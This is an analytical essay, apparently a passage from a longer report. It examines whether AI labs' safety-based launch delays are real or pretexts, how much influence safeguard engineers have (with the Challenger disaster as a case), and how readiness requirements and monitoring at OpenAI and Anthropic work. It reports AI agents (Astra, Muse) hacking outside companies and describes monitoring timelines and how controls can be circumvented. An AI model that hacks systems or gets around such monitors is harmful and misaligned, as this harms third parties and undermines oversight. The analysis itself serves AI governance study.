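One way to tell whether a company is correcting a safeguard rule or avoiding it is to ask if it would still want the change to start with the model after the one about to launch. A company that has found a flaw in a rule usually loses little by waiting one release to fix it. If it needs the new rule immediately, the pending launch is probably part of the reason.

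By this test, the ASL-4 change looks more like a revision, since Anthropic made it seven months before Opus 4 came out. The security footnote looks worse, because Anthropic could have waited until a month after launching Opus 4 to change it, unless its security fell short of the old standard. The pause pledge is harder to classify, because Anthropic dropped it in the same month that, by Amodei's account, it had its first Mythos-class models, but then held those models back anyway.

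Sometimes a company finds a real mistake just before a launch. For example, a classifier might fail because the test counts harmless answers as successful jailbreaks. Delaying the release would then be pointless, so the company should correct the test. It can show that the test was at fault by publishing the results under both the old rule and the new one. Doing the same for Opus 4 would have required Anthropic to disclose whether its security met the ASL-3 standard as it stood on May 13.

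## How can an outsider tell a safety delay from a pretext?

When a company postpones a launch and gives safety as the reason, critics may suspect that it was short of computing capacity, behind schedule or looking for publicity, and chose the most flattering explanation.

A stated safety reason is a pretext if the delay would have happened anyway for another reason. Safety caused the delay if the company would have released the model on the original date had engineers finished the safeguard on time and everything else stayed the same.

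A company can also use a real safety reason as a pretext for part of a delay. In the earlier invented schedule, the model was released 15 days after it was finished, but the product was not ready until day 65, so safety work caused only ten of those days. A company that blamed safety for all 15 would be using it as a pretext for the other five.

The definition gives an odd result if the hardware to serve customers arrives on the day the safeguards are finished. Finishing the safeguards sooner would not have made the release any earlier, so a company that mentions only the safeguards is giving a pretext, even if it would have waited for them. To describe the delay accurately, the company would have to name both causes.

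### Mixed motives and good publicity

Executives often have several reasons to wait. In the invented cases below, waiting costs the company $20 million.

| Case | Expected loss avoided by finishing the safeguards | Other gain from waiting | Decision | Decision if the safeguards had been ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretext | $5 million | $30 million, from better hardware | Wait | Wait |
| Mixed motives | $15 million | $10 million, from publicity | Wait | Release |
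| Safety reason with good publicity | $40 million | $10 million, from publicity | Wait | Release |

With mixed motives, neither the safety gain nor the publicity would have been enough to justify the delay alone. The company might not have waited without the publicity, but safety was not a pretext, because the company would not have waited if the safeguards had been ready. In the last case, it would have waited even if nobody had noticed.

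A company's safety reason for a delay can be true even if the company benefits from looking careful. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, intends his company to benefit from responsible practices. He says that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then become more interested in the practice. He calls this the "Race to the Top". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when that hurts its interests, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has no real choice.

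People also argue about whether the executives are sincere. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Clark and Amodei weren't faking their concern. But sincerity doesn't establish why a particular launch was delayed, because executives who care about safety can still run out of chips and blame a classifier, and fear of a lawsuit can lead even cynical executives to delay.

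### Why an announcement proves little

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a belief. It is easiest to use with odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio compares how often the evidence would appear in two situations:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence, if safety caused the delay) / P(evidence, if the delay would have happened anyway)

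Suppose an outsider gives even odds that safety caused a delay, and the company then announces that it did. Suppose also that companies give a safety reason for 90 percent of the delays that safety caused and 90 percent of delays with other causes. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the announcement leaves the outsider's odds unchanged.

Now suppose the outsider finds that the company had published a release criterion before the delay, and that the model had not met it. If this is true of 60 percent of the delays that safety caused and 20 percent of the others, the likelihood ratio is 3. An outsider who started at even odds would move to three to one, or a 75 percent chance that safety caused the delay. One who started at 20 percent would move only to about 43 percent.

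The absence of such a criterion is also evidence, but against safety as the cause. The criterion would be missing from 40 percent of the delays that safety caused and 80 percent of the others, so the person who started with even odds should lower the probability that safety caused the delay to 33 percent.

An outsider can multiply the likelihood ratios from several pieces of evidence only if the pieces are independent given the cause of the delay. Often they aren't, because a company that publishes a criterion is probably also more willing to let outsiders check it.

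For a real announcement, the ratio falls below 1 if companies often keep quiet about delays caused by safety concerns but readily cite safety to explain other delays. It rises above 1 when a false statement would be risky, as in a share prospectus, or when the reason is embarrassing. Calling a model too dangerous to release also advertises it. OpenAI had less to gain from admitting that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor in tests of honesty, so that explanation deserves more trust.

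### What to look for

A criterion published before a delay is useful because the company could not have chosen it to justify that delay. The criterion has to be specific, such as a maximum number of successful jailbreaks, because "stronger safeguards" can describe almost any state of the work.

Outsiders also need a way to check whether the model met the criterion. This could be access to the model, to the company's test results, or to someone independent who has seen both. If outsiders have none of these, the company can move the date and still claim it followed the rule.

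Lost sales are ambiguous evidence of why a company delayed a release. A company that gives up sales probably isn't waiting only for publicity. But a company without enough chips loses sales too, so large losses don't rule out a delay that the company couldn't avoid.

To tell a safety delay from a pretext, an outsider has to look for something else that would have held up the release. The usual candidates are a shortage of computing capacity, faults in the product, a rival's launch that makes the model look weak, and a share sale. A share sale can delay or hasten a release, since executives may want to look careful before investors buy, or may want their best model on the market by then.

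An outsider can also compare the release date with the date the safeguard was ready. If the company finishes a classifier on June 1 but releases the model in August, something else was probably delaying the release. If it releases the model while the classifier is still failing, executives didn't really require a working classifier. This comparison is weaker evidence when the company itself decides whether the classifier is finished, because it can announce this on whatever day suits the launch.

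### Six delays compared

| Delay | Criterion public beforehand? | Can outsiders check it? | Cost of waiting | Other possible cause | Did release follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | No | Partly, using the smaller versions | Few lost sales | Publicity | Yes, in stages over nine months |
| OpenAI's open-weight model, 2025 | Yes, a capability threshold | Yes, after release | About three weeks | Product work; a rival's launch | Yes |
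| Mythos, 2026 | No specific level | Hardly | Much of a lead of several months, according to Amodei | Computing capacity | Yes, in June |
| Astra, 2026 | Thresholds, but no pass mark for safeguards | Partly | Some weeks | Unfinished product or capacity | Yes, two days after OpenAI declared the safeguards sufficient |
| Meta's Muse, 2026 | None known | Only that there had been a security failure | Unknown | Unknown | Not established |
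| Anthropic's pretraining, November 2026 | No | Possibly, through embedded evaluators | Six weeks before the run can start | A missed schedule; computing capacity | Too early to know |

In February 2019, OpenAI described GPT-2, a model that could write plausible text, but published only a small version because it worried that people would use the full model to produce spam or fake news. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Some researchers accused the company of exaggerating the danger for publicity. Tech Trenches treats this as the start of a long pattern of frightening announcements, and points out that Amodei, then at OpenAI, led the research team that built the model.

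The GPT-2 delay probably was not a pretext, however. OpenAI had published the weights of GPT-2's predecessor the previous year and had already finished training GPT-2, so it would probably have released the full version if it had not been concerned about misuse. The delay also brought publicity. OpenAI was giving itself and others time to study the smaller versions rather than waiting for engineers to complete a safeguard, which made it hard to say what would count as ready.

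The open-weight delay does better on most of the tests. On July 11, 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the company was postponing a model it had planned to launch the following week. He said OpenAI needed more time for safety tests and could not take the weights back once people had downloaded them. The company released the model on August 5, after fine-tuning test versions to see how dangerous they could become in biology and hacking. It reported that even these versions stayed below its High threshold, which it had published in April. Other researchers could then repeat the experiment on the same weights.

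OpenAI may also have had a commercial reason to wait. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2, a strong open-weight model, on the day of Altman's post, and OpenAI could have used three more weeks to improve its own. But Altman had already postponed the model in June, citing an unexpected research result. OpenAI was evidently willing to give a reason other than safety for a delay, which makes the safety reason it gave a month later somewhat more believable.

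A safety delay that nobody announces at the time is unlikely to be a publicity stunt. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), citing Bloomberg, reports that Anthropic held back Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 over a concern that it could help someone make biological weapons. Rivals were hurrying to launch their own models, and Amodei was closing a funding round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. Anthropic's policy had set the relevant threshold in advance. After almost a week of tests, staff concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and the company released it. The story became public about three months later and relies heavily on Anthropic's own account.

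### Mythos and the shortage of computing capacity

Limited computing capacity could also explain why Anthropic offered Mythos only to selected partners until June 2026. According to Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, the company can limit usage, delay new customers or buy scarcer computing power elsewhere if new data centers arrive late.

That analysis is about Anthropic's growth in general and is not evidence that capacity delayed Mythos. If capacity did delay it, Anthropic must have found a lot more by June, or used prices and usage limits to control demand. Comparing the dates when new clusters came online with the dates when the safeguards passed their tests would help separate the two explanations, but outsiders have neither set of dates. Both explanations could also be true, since a company that has to wait for safeguards has less reason to hurry with the hardware.

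Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration for a share sale. Anthropic ended the hold on June 9 by releasing Fable 5 to the public, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a critical and often sarcastic article. Having its best model on sale would have helped Anthropic with investors. This gives some reason to doubt that the safeguards alone set the June date, but it doesn't explain why the company held the model back.

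### Astra and Muse

The outside evidence on Astra's delay is unusually good. A White House official knew about the delay in August, and Hugging Face, the victim in July, had disclosed the attack before OpenAI found that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI did not invent the attack, though it may have benefited from describing Astra as dangerously capable.

Much less is known about Muse, a model from Meta. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that in September Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described the launch delay. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Muse hacked another company during a cybersecurity test, a real security failure that Meta disclosed on August 5. Meta said that a misconfiguration by Irregular, the startup running the test, had let the model reach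 the internet.

In September, Zuckerberg mentioned the delay while arguing against an industry-wide slowdown. As Freedom Bunker summarizes his position, AI companies should police themselves without needing anyone's permission or a cartel. The delay helped his argument because it was an example of Meta policing itself. But his reason for mentioning the delay is separate from Meta's reason for delaying the model, so his account can be true even though it supported his argument.

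### Anthropic's November delay

The most direct accusation of pretext concerns the six-week delay to Anthropic's next pretraining run. Freedom Bunker quotes an X user who claimed that Anthropic missed its schedule, "rebrands the delay as heroic moral restraint", and wants a law to make competitors wait while it catches up. If the claim is true, the run would have started late even with the security work finished.

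The blog Tech Trenches objects that no outsider saw the original date or can judge when Anthropic is ready. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who signs off on risk assessments before more powerful training runs, is an Anthropic employee. The blog also notes that the announcement came 11 days after Anthropic's stock market debut, and that the products the company was selling that quarter came out on time.

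Amodei replies that six weeks is substantial in this industry. He also wrote that holding back models had led to "costly delays", as Scripps News reported. Both points answer the objection that the delay was trivial, but they don't show that the run would otherwise have started in November, because a company that had simply missed its schedule would lose the same six weeks.

Anthropic may also have given up less than a six-week delay suggests. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group, to estimate how much the delay would slow the arrival of dangerous capabilities. The median estimate was two to three days, which he thought slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continued. The estimate doesn't cover sales, so the delay could still have reduced those more.

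Anthropic's prospectus, the S-1, is the best evidence against the accusation. The company disclosed the pretraining delay there on October 26, before the planned November start, so it did not invent the explanation after missing the date or listing its shares. NDTV reports that the disclosure was in a section of about 94 pages on risks to investors, which is an unlikely place to seek publicity. However, managers can know in October that they will miss a November date, so an unmentioned problem with hardware or data could still have caused the delay.

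In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic was understating to investors how much it would give up for safety, because it wanted to look like a normal company. If so, it had little reason to exaggerate a safety delay in the filing. He also took the filing to mean that Anthropic would slow down only if the rest of the industry did. That fits poorly with Amodei's essay five weeks later, which presented the delay as a voluntary step. This difference may not change the facts of the delay, but the company seems to have described it to suit each audience.

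Computing power may have been another constraint. Mowshowitz found that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, so it was not short of money, but he expected it to need more computing power than the roughly $800 billion worth it had already committed to buy. Freedom Bunker also cites competition from Google, which released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18. Falling behind Google would give Anthropic a reason to want its rivals slowed down, but also a reason to start its own training sooner, so the theory works only if something else prevented the run from starting.

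The 11-day gap is weak evidence. Tech Trenches lists a model launch on September 22, the public filing on October 26, another launch on November 9 and the debut on November 19. Of the 91 days from September 1 to November 30, 46 fell on one of those dates or within the 11 days after it, so an announcement on a random day had about a 50 percent chance of doing so. Even if a company that times its announcements always chose such a day, a gap of 11 days or less would be only about twice as likely with deliberate timing as without it. The gap would also support only the claim that Anthropic timed the essay, not the claim that it made up the reason for the delay.

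A false statement in the S-1 would carry legal risk, so security work probably did delay the run, but the evidence that it caused the full six-week delay is weaker.

### What the share price can't show

Two reports of the rise in Anthropic's share price on November 30 differ because they refer to different times of day, and both are roughly right. Tech Trenches gives about 7 percent, while the Associated Press report carried by WPXI gives 15.9 percent. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Gap Up* lists the shares at $98.85 during trading, up 7.6 percent from the previous close of $91.88. They closed at $106.45, up 15.9 percent on the day.

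The essay was only one possible cause. MSCI was about to add the shares to its global indexes, so funds that track those indexes needed to buy them that day. CFi.CN's *AI安全框架与MSCI纳入提振Anthropic股价* (2026) also credits favorable ratings from several banks and buying by investors after the shares had fallen below their initial price of $83. The recovery had already begun. EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI's Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026) reports a rise of roughly 11 percent on the Friday before the essay.

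An analyst also cannot subtract a standard amount for the effect of index funds. SpaceX's shares fell nearly 7 percent on the day in July when it joined another index, the Nasdaq 100, according to The Standard's *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride* (2026).

Even if the essay had caused the whole rise, that would not show why Anthropic delayed the run. Investors might have believed the safety reason and trusted the company more. They might have been relieved that the delay was only six weeks, or expected a speed limit to protect Anthropic from competitors. They could have had any of these reactions whether the reason was true or false.

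Insiders' financial interests don't show whether the delay was a pretext either. Amodei and his sister Daniela, a co-founder, each sold about $280 million of shares at the initial price, according to CFi.CN, so they gained nothing on those shares from the later rise. But as many as 303 million previously restricted securities could become eligible for sale on December 15, and their holders would want a high price then regardless of why the training run was delayed.

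## Do the engineers who build the safeguards influence the decision?

At OpenAI, the chief executive can approve a release even if every safeguard engineer objects. The engineers may still influence the decision, because they usually know far more than the chief executive about whether a classifier works. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) calls the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over the decision "real authority". Executives can have formal authority without real authority if they know so little that their best option is to follow a subordinate's advice.

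### When executives follow advice

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a boss and a subordinate choose among projects that look identical until someone investigates them. The boss learns what each project is worth with probability E, and the subordinate learns it with probability e. A boss who has learned this picks her own favorite. A boss who hasn't accepts the subordinate's recommendation, if he has one. The subordinate therefore decides in effect with probability

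(1 − E) × e

Suppose executives have a 30 percent chance of understanding the state of a model's safeguards and the engineers have an 80 percent chance. The engineers' recommendation then determines the decision when they understand the safeguards and the executives don't, which happens 56 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.8). If the executives study the safeguards until their chance is also 80 percent, that figure falls to 16 percent (0.2 × 0.8).

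Even 56 percent is too high an estimate of how often the engineers change the result, because they and the executives may want the same thing. If the two groups agree on the best option 75 percent of the time, the engineers' advice leads in only 14 percent of cases to an option that an informed executive would not have chosen.

Aghion and Tirole also assume that an uninformed boss follows the recommendation. They point out that this depends on the payoffs, since choosing blindly could be disastrous and accepting the subordinate's favorite is at least as good as doing nothing. An AI launch is different because executives who know little about the safeguards can still release the AI model on the planned date.

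In the earlier invented example, waiting five days cost $20 million and avoided an expected loss of $40 million. If the executives aren't sure the engineers are right, and waiting achieves nothing if the engineers are wrong, the executives will wait only if they think the engineers are more than 50 percent likely to be right. If a rival's launch raises the cost of waiting to $50 million, the executives will release the model even if they fully believe the engineers. Engineers' knowledge therefore gives them influence only when executives trust it and the loss that waiting would avoid is large enough relative to the cost of waiting.

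In Aghion and Tirole's model, a boss investigates more when she has more at stake and when her subordinate's aims differ more from hers. Engineers may therefore have more real authority over a routine update than over a flagship AI model. Aghion and Tirole's subordinate also has more real authority when the boss is overworked or the decision is urgent, because the boss has less time to check.

### The case for leverage

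The argument that safeguard engineers can move a release date has five premises:

1. Engineers estimate how long the safeguards will take, and executives have no better estimate.
2. Engineers write the criteria that the safeguards have to pass.
3. Engineers run the tests and report the results.
4. Engineers can decline to certify that the safeguards are ready.
5. The company will not release the model without that certification.

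If all five premises are true and the schedule for the safeguards has no slack, the release is delayed by ten days when engineers find a flaw that takes ten days to fix. Without the fixed requirement in the last premise, the engineers can only try to persuade the people who decide on the release to wait.

Safeguard engineers are best placed to estimate how long their own work will take, but much of the schedule depends on other people. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky (2026), who works at Anthropic and led that year's rewrite of its scaling policy, describes the company's work against jailbreaks. He explains that engineers had to build the classifiers into production systems and keep them cheap to run. Other staff had to handle complaints about false alarms, decide which customers to exempt, and get partners that sell the model to use the same classifiers. Many of these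 people were busy with other priorities.

Executives can change those priorities, as Anthropic's did when they moved more than 100 technical employees to safety and security work. Engineers may also become easier to replace. OpenAI expects AI models to do most security work soon, so it would depend less on any particular team's labor or estimates. Someone would still have to judge the models' work.

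Karnofsky says people were confused about what the ASL-3 security standard required. Some thought Anthropic had to stop even sophisticated technical employees with authorized access from stealing the model weights, while others thought the standard didn't cover them. He considers the stricter goal unrealistic in the time Anthropic had, and thinks the company would probably have met the looser one even without its limits on outbound traffic. Whether the security work was finished or far from finished therefore depended on who interpreted the standard. Anthropic's leadership settled the question by amending the policy shortly before the company released Claude Opus 4.

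Engineers have the most influence when their tests produce evidence that executives can't easily dismiss. But a strict requirement can put pressure on the people who report the results. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organization GovAI, describes Anthropic's argument that its old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, because doing so would have triggered very costly protections or even a pause. Karnofsky likewise felt that Anthropic's risk assessment was under "distortive pressure".

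An engineer's refusal to certify the safeguards stops a release only if nobody else can certify them. Otherwise, executives can give the job to someone else or ask another team for a second opinion. That may be reasonable, because engineers can be too cautious or misread a test. A refusal can still matter if the engineer is respected and the executives would have to explain why they ignored it.

OpenAI staff have more influence during training, when the company expects them to pause an activity if they can't quickly clear a serious alert. This resembles what Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation, in which the subordinate acts without prior approval and the boss can reverse the action but loses something by doing so.

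In August 2026, OpenAI required Astra research to move to more secure systems, and how quickly engineers moved the work determined when it could resume. But the company's leaders had imposed the requirement and could have relaxed it.

An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* didn't always require a halt either. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that Anthropic could not put in place immediately, the company promised to reduce the risk to "acceptable levels" in the meantime. So an engineer with an unfinished classifier could have faced an argument about whether a temporary measure was good enough.

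Requirements are also vulnerable when they would take too long to meet. Anthropic's staff understood the next security standard, ASL-4, to require protection against state-backed attackers. According to Karnofsky, the company's leaders thought there was a reasonable probability that its models would need such protection within two years. He saw no plausible way to have it ready without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting models so heavily that the effect would be similar. The urgency that had driven the ASL-3 work disappeared. He pushed for a different policy for about a year before Anthropic adopted one.

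This suggests that a requirement gives engineers the most leverage when hard work and a short delay would be enough to meet it. If the delay would last years, executives are more likely to change the requirement. Karnofsky's role also shows that influential staff may favor a less binding rule. He thinks Anthropic shouldn't slow down if other developers don't.

### Safeguard work can bring a release forward

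Engineers who finish a safeguard early may speed up the release, as Anthropic's may have done with Claude Opus 4.

Whether this makes the world more dangerous depends on what executives would have done without the safeguards. The table uses the earlier invented figures, in which everything else is ready by day 70 and the safeguards lower the chance of a serious incident from 3 percent to 1 percent.

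| What executives do | Safeguards finished on day 75 | Safeguards finished on day 70 | What the engineers change by finishing early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the safeguards | Release on day 75, 1% risk | Release on day 70, 1% risk | The date |
| Release on day 70 regardless | Release on day 70, 3% risk | Release on day 70, 1% risk | The risk |

Engineers can therefore make a release much safer without influencing its date. Karnofsky, for example, believes Anthropic's models resist jailbreaks for certain dangerous uses better than they would have without something like the scaling policy, and says researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because of it. Anthropic intended this effect. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company's announcement of the rewrite, describes the original policy as "an internal forcing function". Karnofsky isn't sure that the result justified all the effort,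 and better classifiers don't show that any launch was delayed.

Another objection is that by letting a company sell its model sooner, safeguards also help it pay for the next one, which may be more dangerous. If each release carried a 1 percent risk instead of 3 percent, the company would have to release about three times as many models to create the same total risk. Bringing each release forward by a few days wouldn't triple the number of releases. But this comparison assumes that later models are no more dangerous, so it can't fully answer the objection.

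### The Challenger launch decision

On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch, killing all seven people on board. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that the seals in a joint of the right booster rocket had failed. The night before, engineers had argued against the launch because of those seals, and the commission published detailed testimony from both sides.

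Morton Thiokol, a NASA contractor, built Challenger's boosters. Its engineers feared that cold would harden the O-rings in the booster joints and make them seal too slowly. On the coldest previous launch, in January 1985, the rings were at 53°F. The forecast for Challenger's planned launch time was about 26°F.

After the 1985 flight, engineers had found black grease between the rings, a sign that hot gas had got past the first ring. But gas had also passed a ring on a flight launched at 75°F, so NASA could question whether temperature was the cause. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who had inspected the parts, replied that the signs of leakage were much worse on the cold flight. When someone asked him to quantify the danger, he said he couldn't. He and a colleague had been trying since October to get data on how well the rings sprang back into shape.

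Bob Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching below 53°F. At first, his recommendation seemed likely to stop the launch. Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster program, said he couldn't recommend launching against the engineers' advice. George Hardy, a senior NASA engineering manager, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch over Thiokol's objection.

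Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's booster manager, objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule the day before the flight. No existing rule covered the temperature of the joint, and the shuttle had flown 24 times without one. He warned that a 53-degree minimum might prevent a launch until April.

Thiokol's team then left the call to talk privately. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, argued against launching until they felt nobody was listening. According to Boisjoly, the senior manager, Jerry Mason, told Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Mason, Lund, Kilminster and one other manager made the final decision to recommend the launch. They relied on tests in which a badly damaged ring had still sealed, and on the second ring as a backup. They admitted that the temperature data were inconclusive.

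Lund later said that Thiokol had always had to show NASA that it was ready to fly. That night, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." The engineers had too little data to prove that the seals would fail, and nobody had enough to prove that they would work, so the outcome depended on which side had to prove its case.

Mulloy denied telling Thiokol to reconsider. But Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, said in testimony published by the Presidential Commission that NASA had asked for a reassessment because it found the recommendation unacceptable. NASA officials said the engineers' data "didn't hold together", according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their position at NASA's urging, against their engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer.

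McDonald kept arguing for a delay, but Kilminster signed the recommendation. Mulloy told the commission that he didn't know of anyone asking McDonald to sign, and that Kilminster normally signed such papers. As long as Kilminster was willing to sign, McDonald's opposition couldn't stop the launch.

The most senior launch officials never heard about the argument. The Presidential Commission found it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts. They followed a recommendation from below, as Aghion and Tirole's model predicts, but it came from managers who had already overruled the engineers. If an objection has to go through three managers, and each independently passes it on 80 percent of the time, it reaches the top only 51 percent of the time. In the earlier example, that would reduce the engineers' chance of settling the matter from 56 percent to about 29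 percent.

### What carries over to AI releases

An AI company can shift the burden of proof in the same way. Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 without having shown that the model was dangerous. More than nine months later, Karnofsky wrote that the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite running a large randomized trial. If the policy had required staff to prove the danger, Anthropic could have launched the model without the new protections.

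Part of Boisjoly's problem was that his evidence came too late. Aghion and Tirole distinguish hard information, which a boss can verify, from soft information, which she has to take on trust. A jailbreak that works every time an executive tries it is hard information, while an engineer's feeling that the team hasn't tested enough is soft. To have hard information before a launch meeting, engineers may need to start testing months earlier.

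The length of the requested delay may also matter. On the afternoon before the launch, Thiokol thought NASA should wait until noon or later the next day. By evening, it was proposing a temperature limit that Mulloy thought could ground the shuttle until April. Executives may be more willing to give engineers ten days to fix a particular flaw than to accept a new rule with no clear end.

Written rules helped only when officials treated them as binding. NASA imposed a formal launch constraint after damage to the shuttle's booster seals in 1985, but Lawrence Mulloy, the booster project manager, waived it for six consecutive flights without the senior officials knowing. A company that repeatedly grants exceptions to a safeguard requirement could also stop noticing the exceptions.

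A company can withdraw a model or repair its safeguards after launch, unless outsiders have copies of the weights, so its executives can reasonably accept more uncertainty than NASA could. NASA could also have solved its immediate problem by waiting for warmer weather, but a company that delays a release still has to finish the classifier.

Thiokol depended on NASA as a customer, while most safeguard engineers work directly for the company that wants to release the model. Everyone knew at once that Challenger had failed, but a company may never learn that its model helped someone commit a crime.

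The Challenger disaster is famous because the engineers were right and their managers overruled them. A national inquiry is unlikely when managers ignore a warning and nothing goes wrong, or when they heed one and postpone a launch that would have been safe. We can therefore learn from Challenger how an objection can fail, but not how often that happens.

### What AI company staff have said

The most useful testimony would come from someone who took part in a decision and could give the planned date, the objection and the new date. None of the staff accounts described so far includes all three.

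The clearest accounts of staff objecting come from the GPT-4o launch, where they complained about rushed tests but OpenAI kept the launch date. At most, staff influenced which version OpenAI would have released if the tests had gone badly.

Japan Today reported that OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns. This is the closest example of safeguard engineers influencing a release decision. But no researcher has publicly described persuading executives to wait, and the problem was the model's behavior, not an unfinished safeguard.

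Michael Dalton said from first-hand knowledge that OpenAI was deliberately slowing research to improve security, but he didn't say that staff had asked for the slowdown. Karnofsky describes how a requirement changed what people at Anthropic worked on. When he discusses the classifiers, he describes stronger protection and better coordination, but not a postponed launch.

Some Anthropic employees apparently expected the scaling policy to bind the company. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled that in almost every conversation on the subject, employees had called the policy an explicit commitment and said outsiders should hold Anthropic to it. The account is second-hand, but engineers who believed the policy was binding would have had good reason to insist on finishing a required safeguard.

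There is very little first-hand evidence that a release date moved because engineers objected that safeguards weren't ready, but it may have happened. Engineers who resign after losing such an argument have more reason to talk to reporters than those who quietly win two more weeks, and current employees may not be free to discuss launch plans. Public testimony could therefore make engineers look less influential than they are.

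### Working slowly on purpose

Engineers who expect executives to ignore their objections could instead work slowly, exaggerate how long a repair will take, or keep adding tests. The accounts of the 2025 and 2026 delays described earlier contain no evidence that anyone did this, but Aghion and Tirole's model shows why engineers might be tempted to.

In the model, a subordinate who still has to answer to a boss wants her to be better informed only if

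β > e

Here e is again the subordinate's own chance of being informed, and β is the share of his ideal benefit he can expect when the boss gets her way. If e is 80 percent, he will help her learn more when β is 90 percent but not when it is 50 percent. Engineers therefore have the most reason to keep executives ignorant when the two groups disagree most.

But this describes a single decision, and a safeguard team works on many releases. Suppose executives think the team's warnings are 80 percent likely to be right. In the invented example, waiting then avoids an expected loss of $32 million at a cost of $20 million, so they wait. Then they discover that the team inflated an estimate, and they now think its warnings are only 40 percent likely to be right. The next time, waiting seems to avoid an expected loss of only $16 million, so they release the model even if the new warning is true.

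The engineers would have gained a few days on one release but lost their influence over a later one. Honest colleagues would lose influence too, because executives may not know whose estimates to believe. Executives might also check the team's work more closely or replace its members, which would reduce its real authority. And if executives release the model anyway, its safeguards will be weaker than they could have been.

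An open objection lets executives check the evidence and look for other solutions, such as a restricted release. It also creates a record of what they knew. But it may damage the engineer's career, and it may fail, as Boisjoly's did. He still accepted that managers had the right to decide after hearing an engineer's advice.

Engineers can still allow for surprises without deceiving anyone. When a repair will probably take ten days but could take twenty if testers find another flaw, they can give executives both estimates and explain why they differ.

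## What would make a readiness requirement hold against an executive who wants to ship?

An executive can usually get past a company's own requirement by rewriting it or by finding someone else to approve the release. That is harder if the model stays blocked by default, or if someone the executive can't replace has to agree to the release. A large enough fine can also make waiting cheaper than shipping.

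The table compares the main measures that companies and governments had adopted or proposed by the end of November 2026.

| Measure | Who checks readiness | Who can block | Stage | Penalty for a breach | Easiest way around it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking evaluation at OpenAI | OpenAI's testers | OpenAI | Before internal use | None from outside | Lower the pass mark |
| Pause by duty staff at OpenAI | Monitors, then duty staff | Duty staff | Training, testing and some internal use | None from outside | Rank fewer alerts as urgent |
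| Safety case, as OpenAI proposes it | A colleague who argues against it, then senior reviewers | Any one senior reviewer | Before and during RL | A worse performance review | Appoint agreeable reviewers |
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | METR | Only Anthropic | All stages | Bad publicity | Withhold evidence |
| White House accord | An internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee | The company | Training and deployment | None in law | Choose a lenient auditor |
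| California and New York laws | The company | The company | Mainly release | Fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations in New York | Publish an undemanding policy |
| EU AI Act and its code | The company, then the European Commission | The company; the Commission for sales in the EU | Development and release | Up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue, or €15 million if that is higher | Call a high risk acceptable |
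| Amodei's proposed law | Government agencies or licensed testers | A regulator | Training, internal use and release | The block itself | Pass the tests without being safe |

### Blocks and pauses inside OpenAI

For Astra and similar models, OpenAI introduced "a blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use". Employees can't use these models until the evaluation is complete, so a late test delays internal deployment unless someone lifts the block. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead, whereas the engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe.

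A block is stronger if the company sets the pass mark before it sees the result. Suppose a classifier is allowed to miss at most 2 percent of attacks and it misses 4 percent. An executive who wants to release the model anyway has to overrule a failed test and leave a record of doing so. Without a pass mark set in advance, the executive can call 4 percent good enough. OpenAI's overview gives no pass mark for the new evaluation and doesn't identify anyone who can override it.

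Duty staff can stop work that is already running. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), classifiers check a model's activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything worrying to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. Staff then have another half hour to rule out a false alarm, so a model could misbehave for about an hour before anyone stops it.

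In September 2026, OpenAI proposed automatically pausing a run if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time. An employee on a night shift would then not have to decide alone to stop an expensive run. But the company would still choose which alerts count as urgent.

### Safety cases before training

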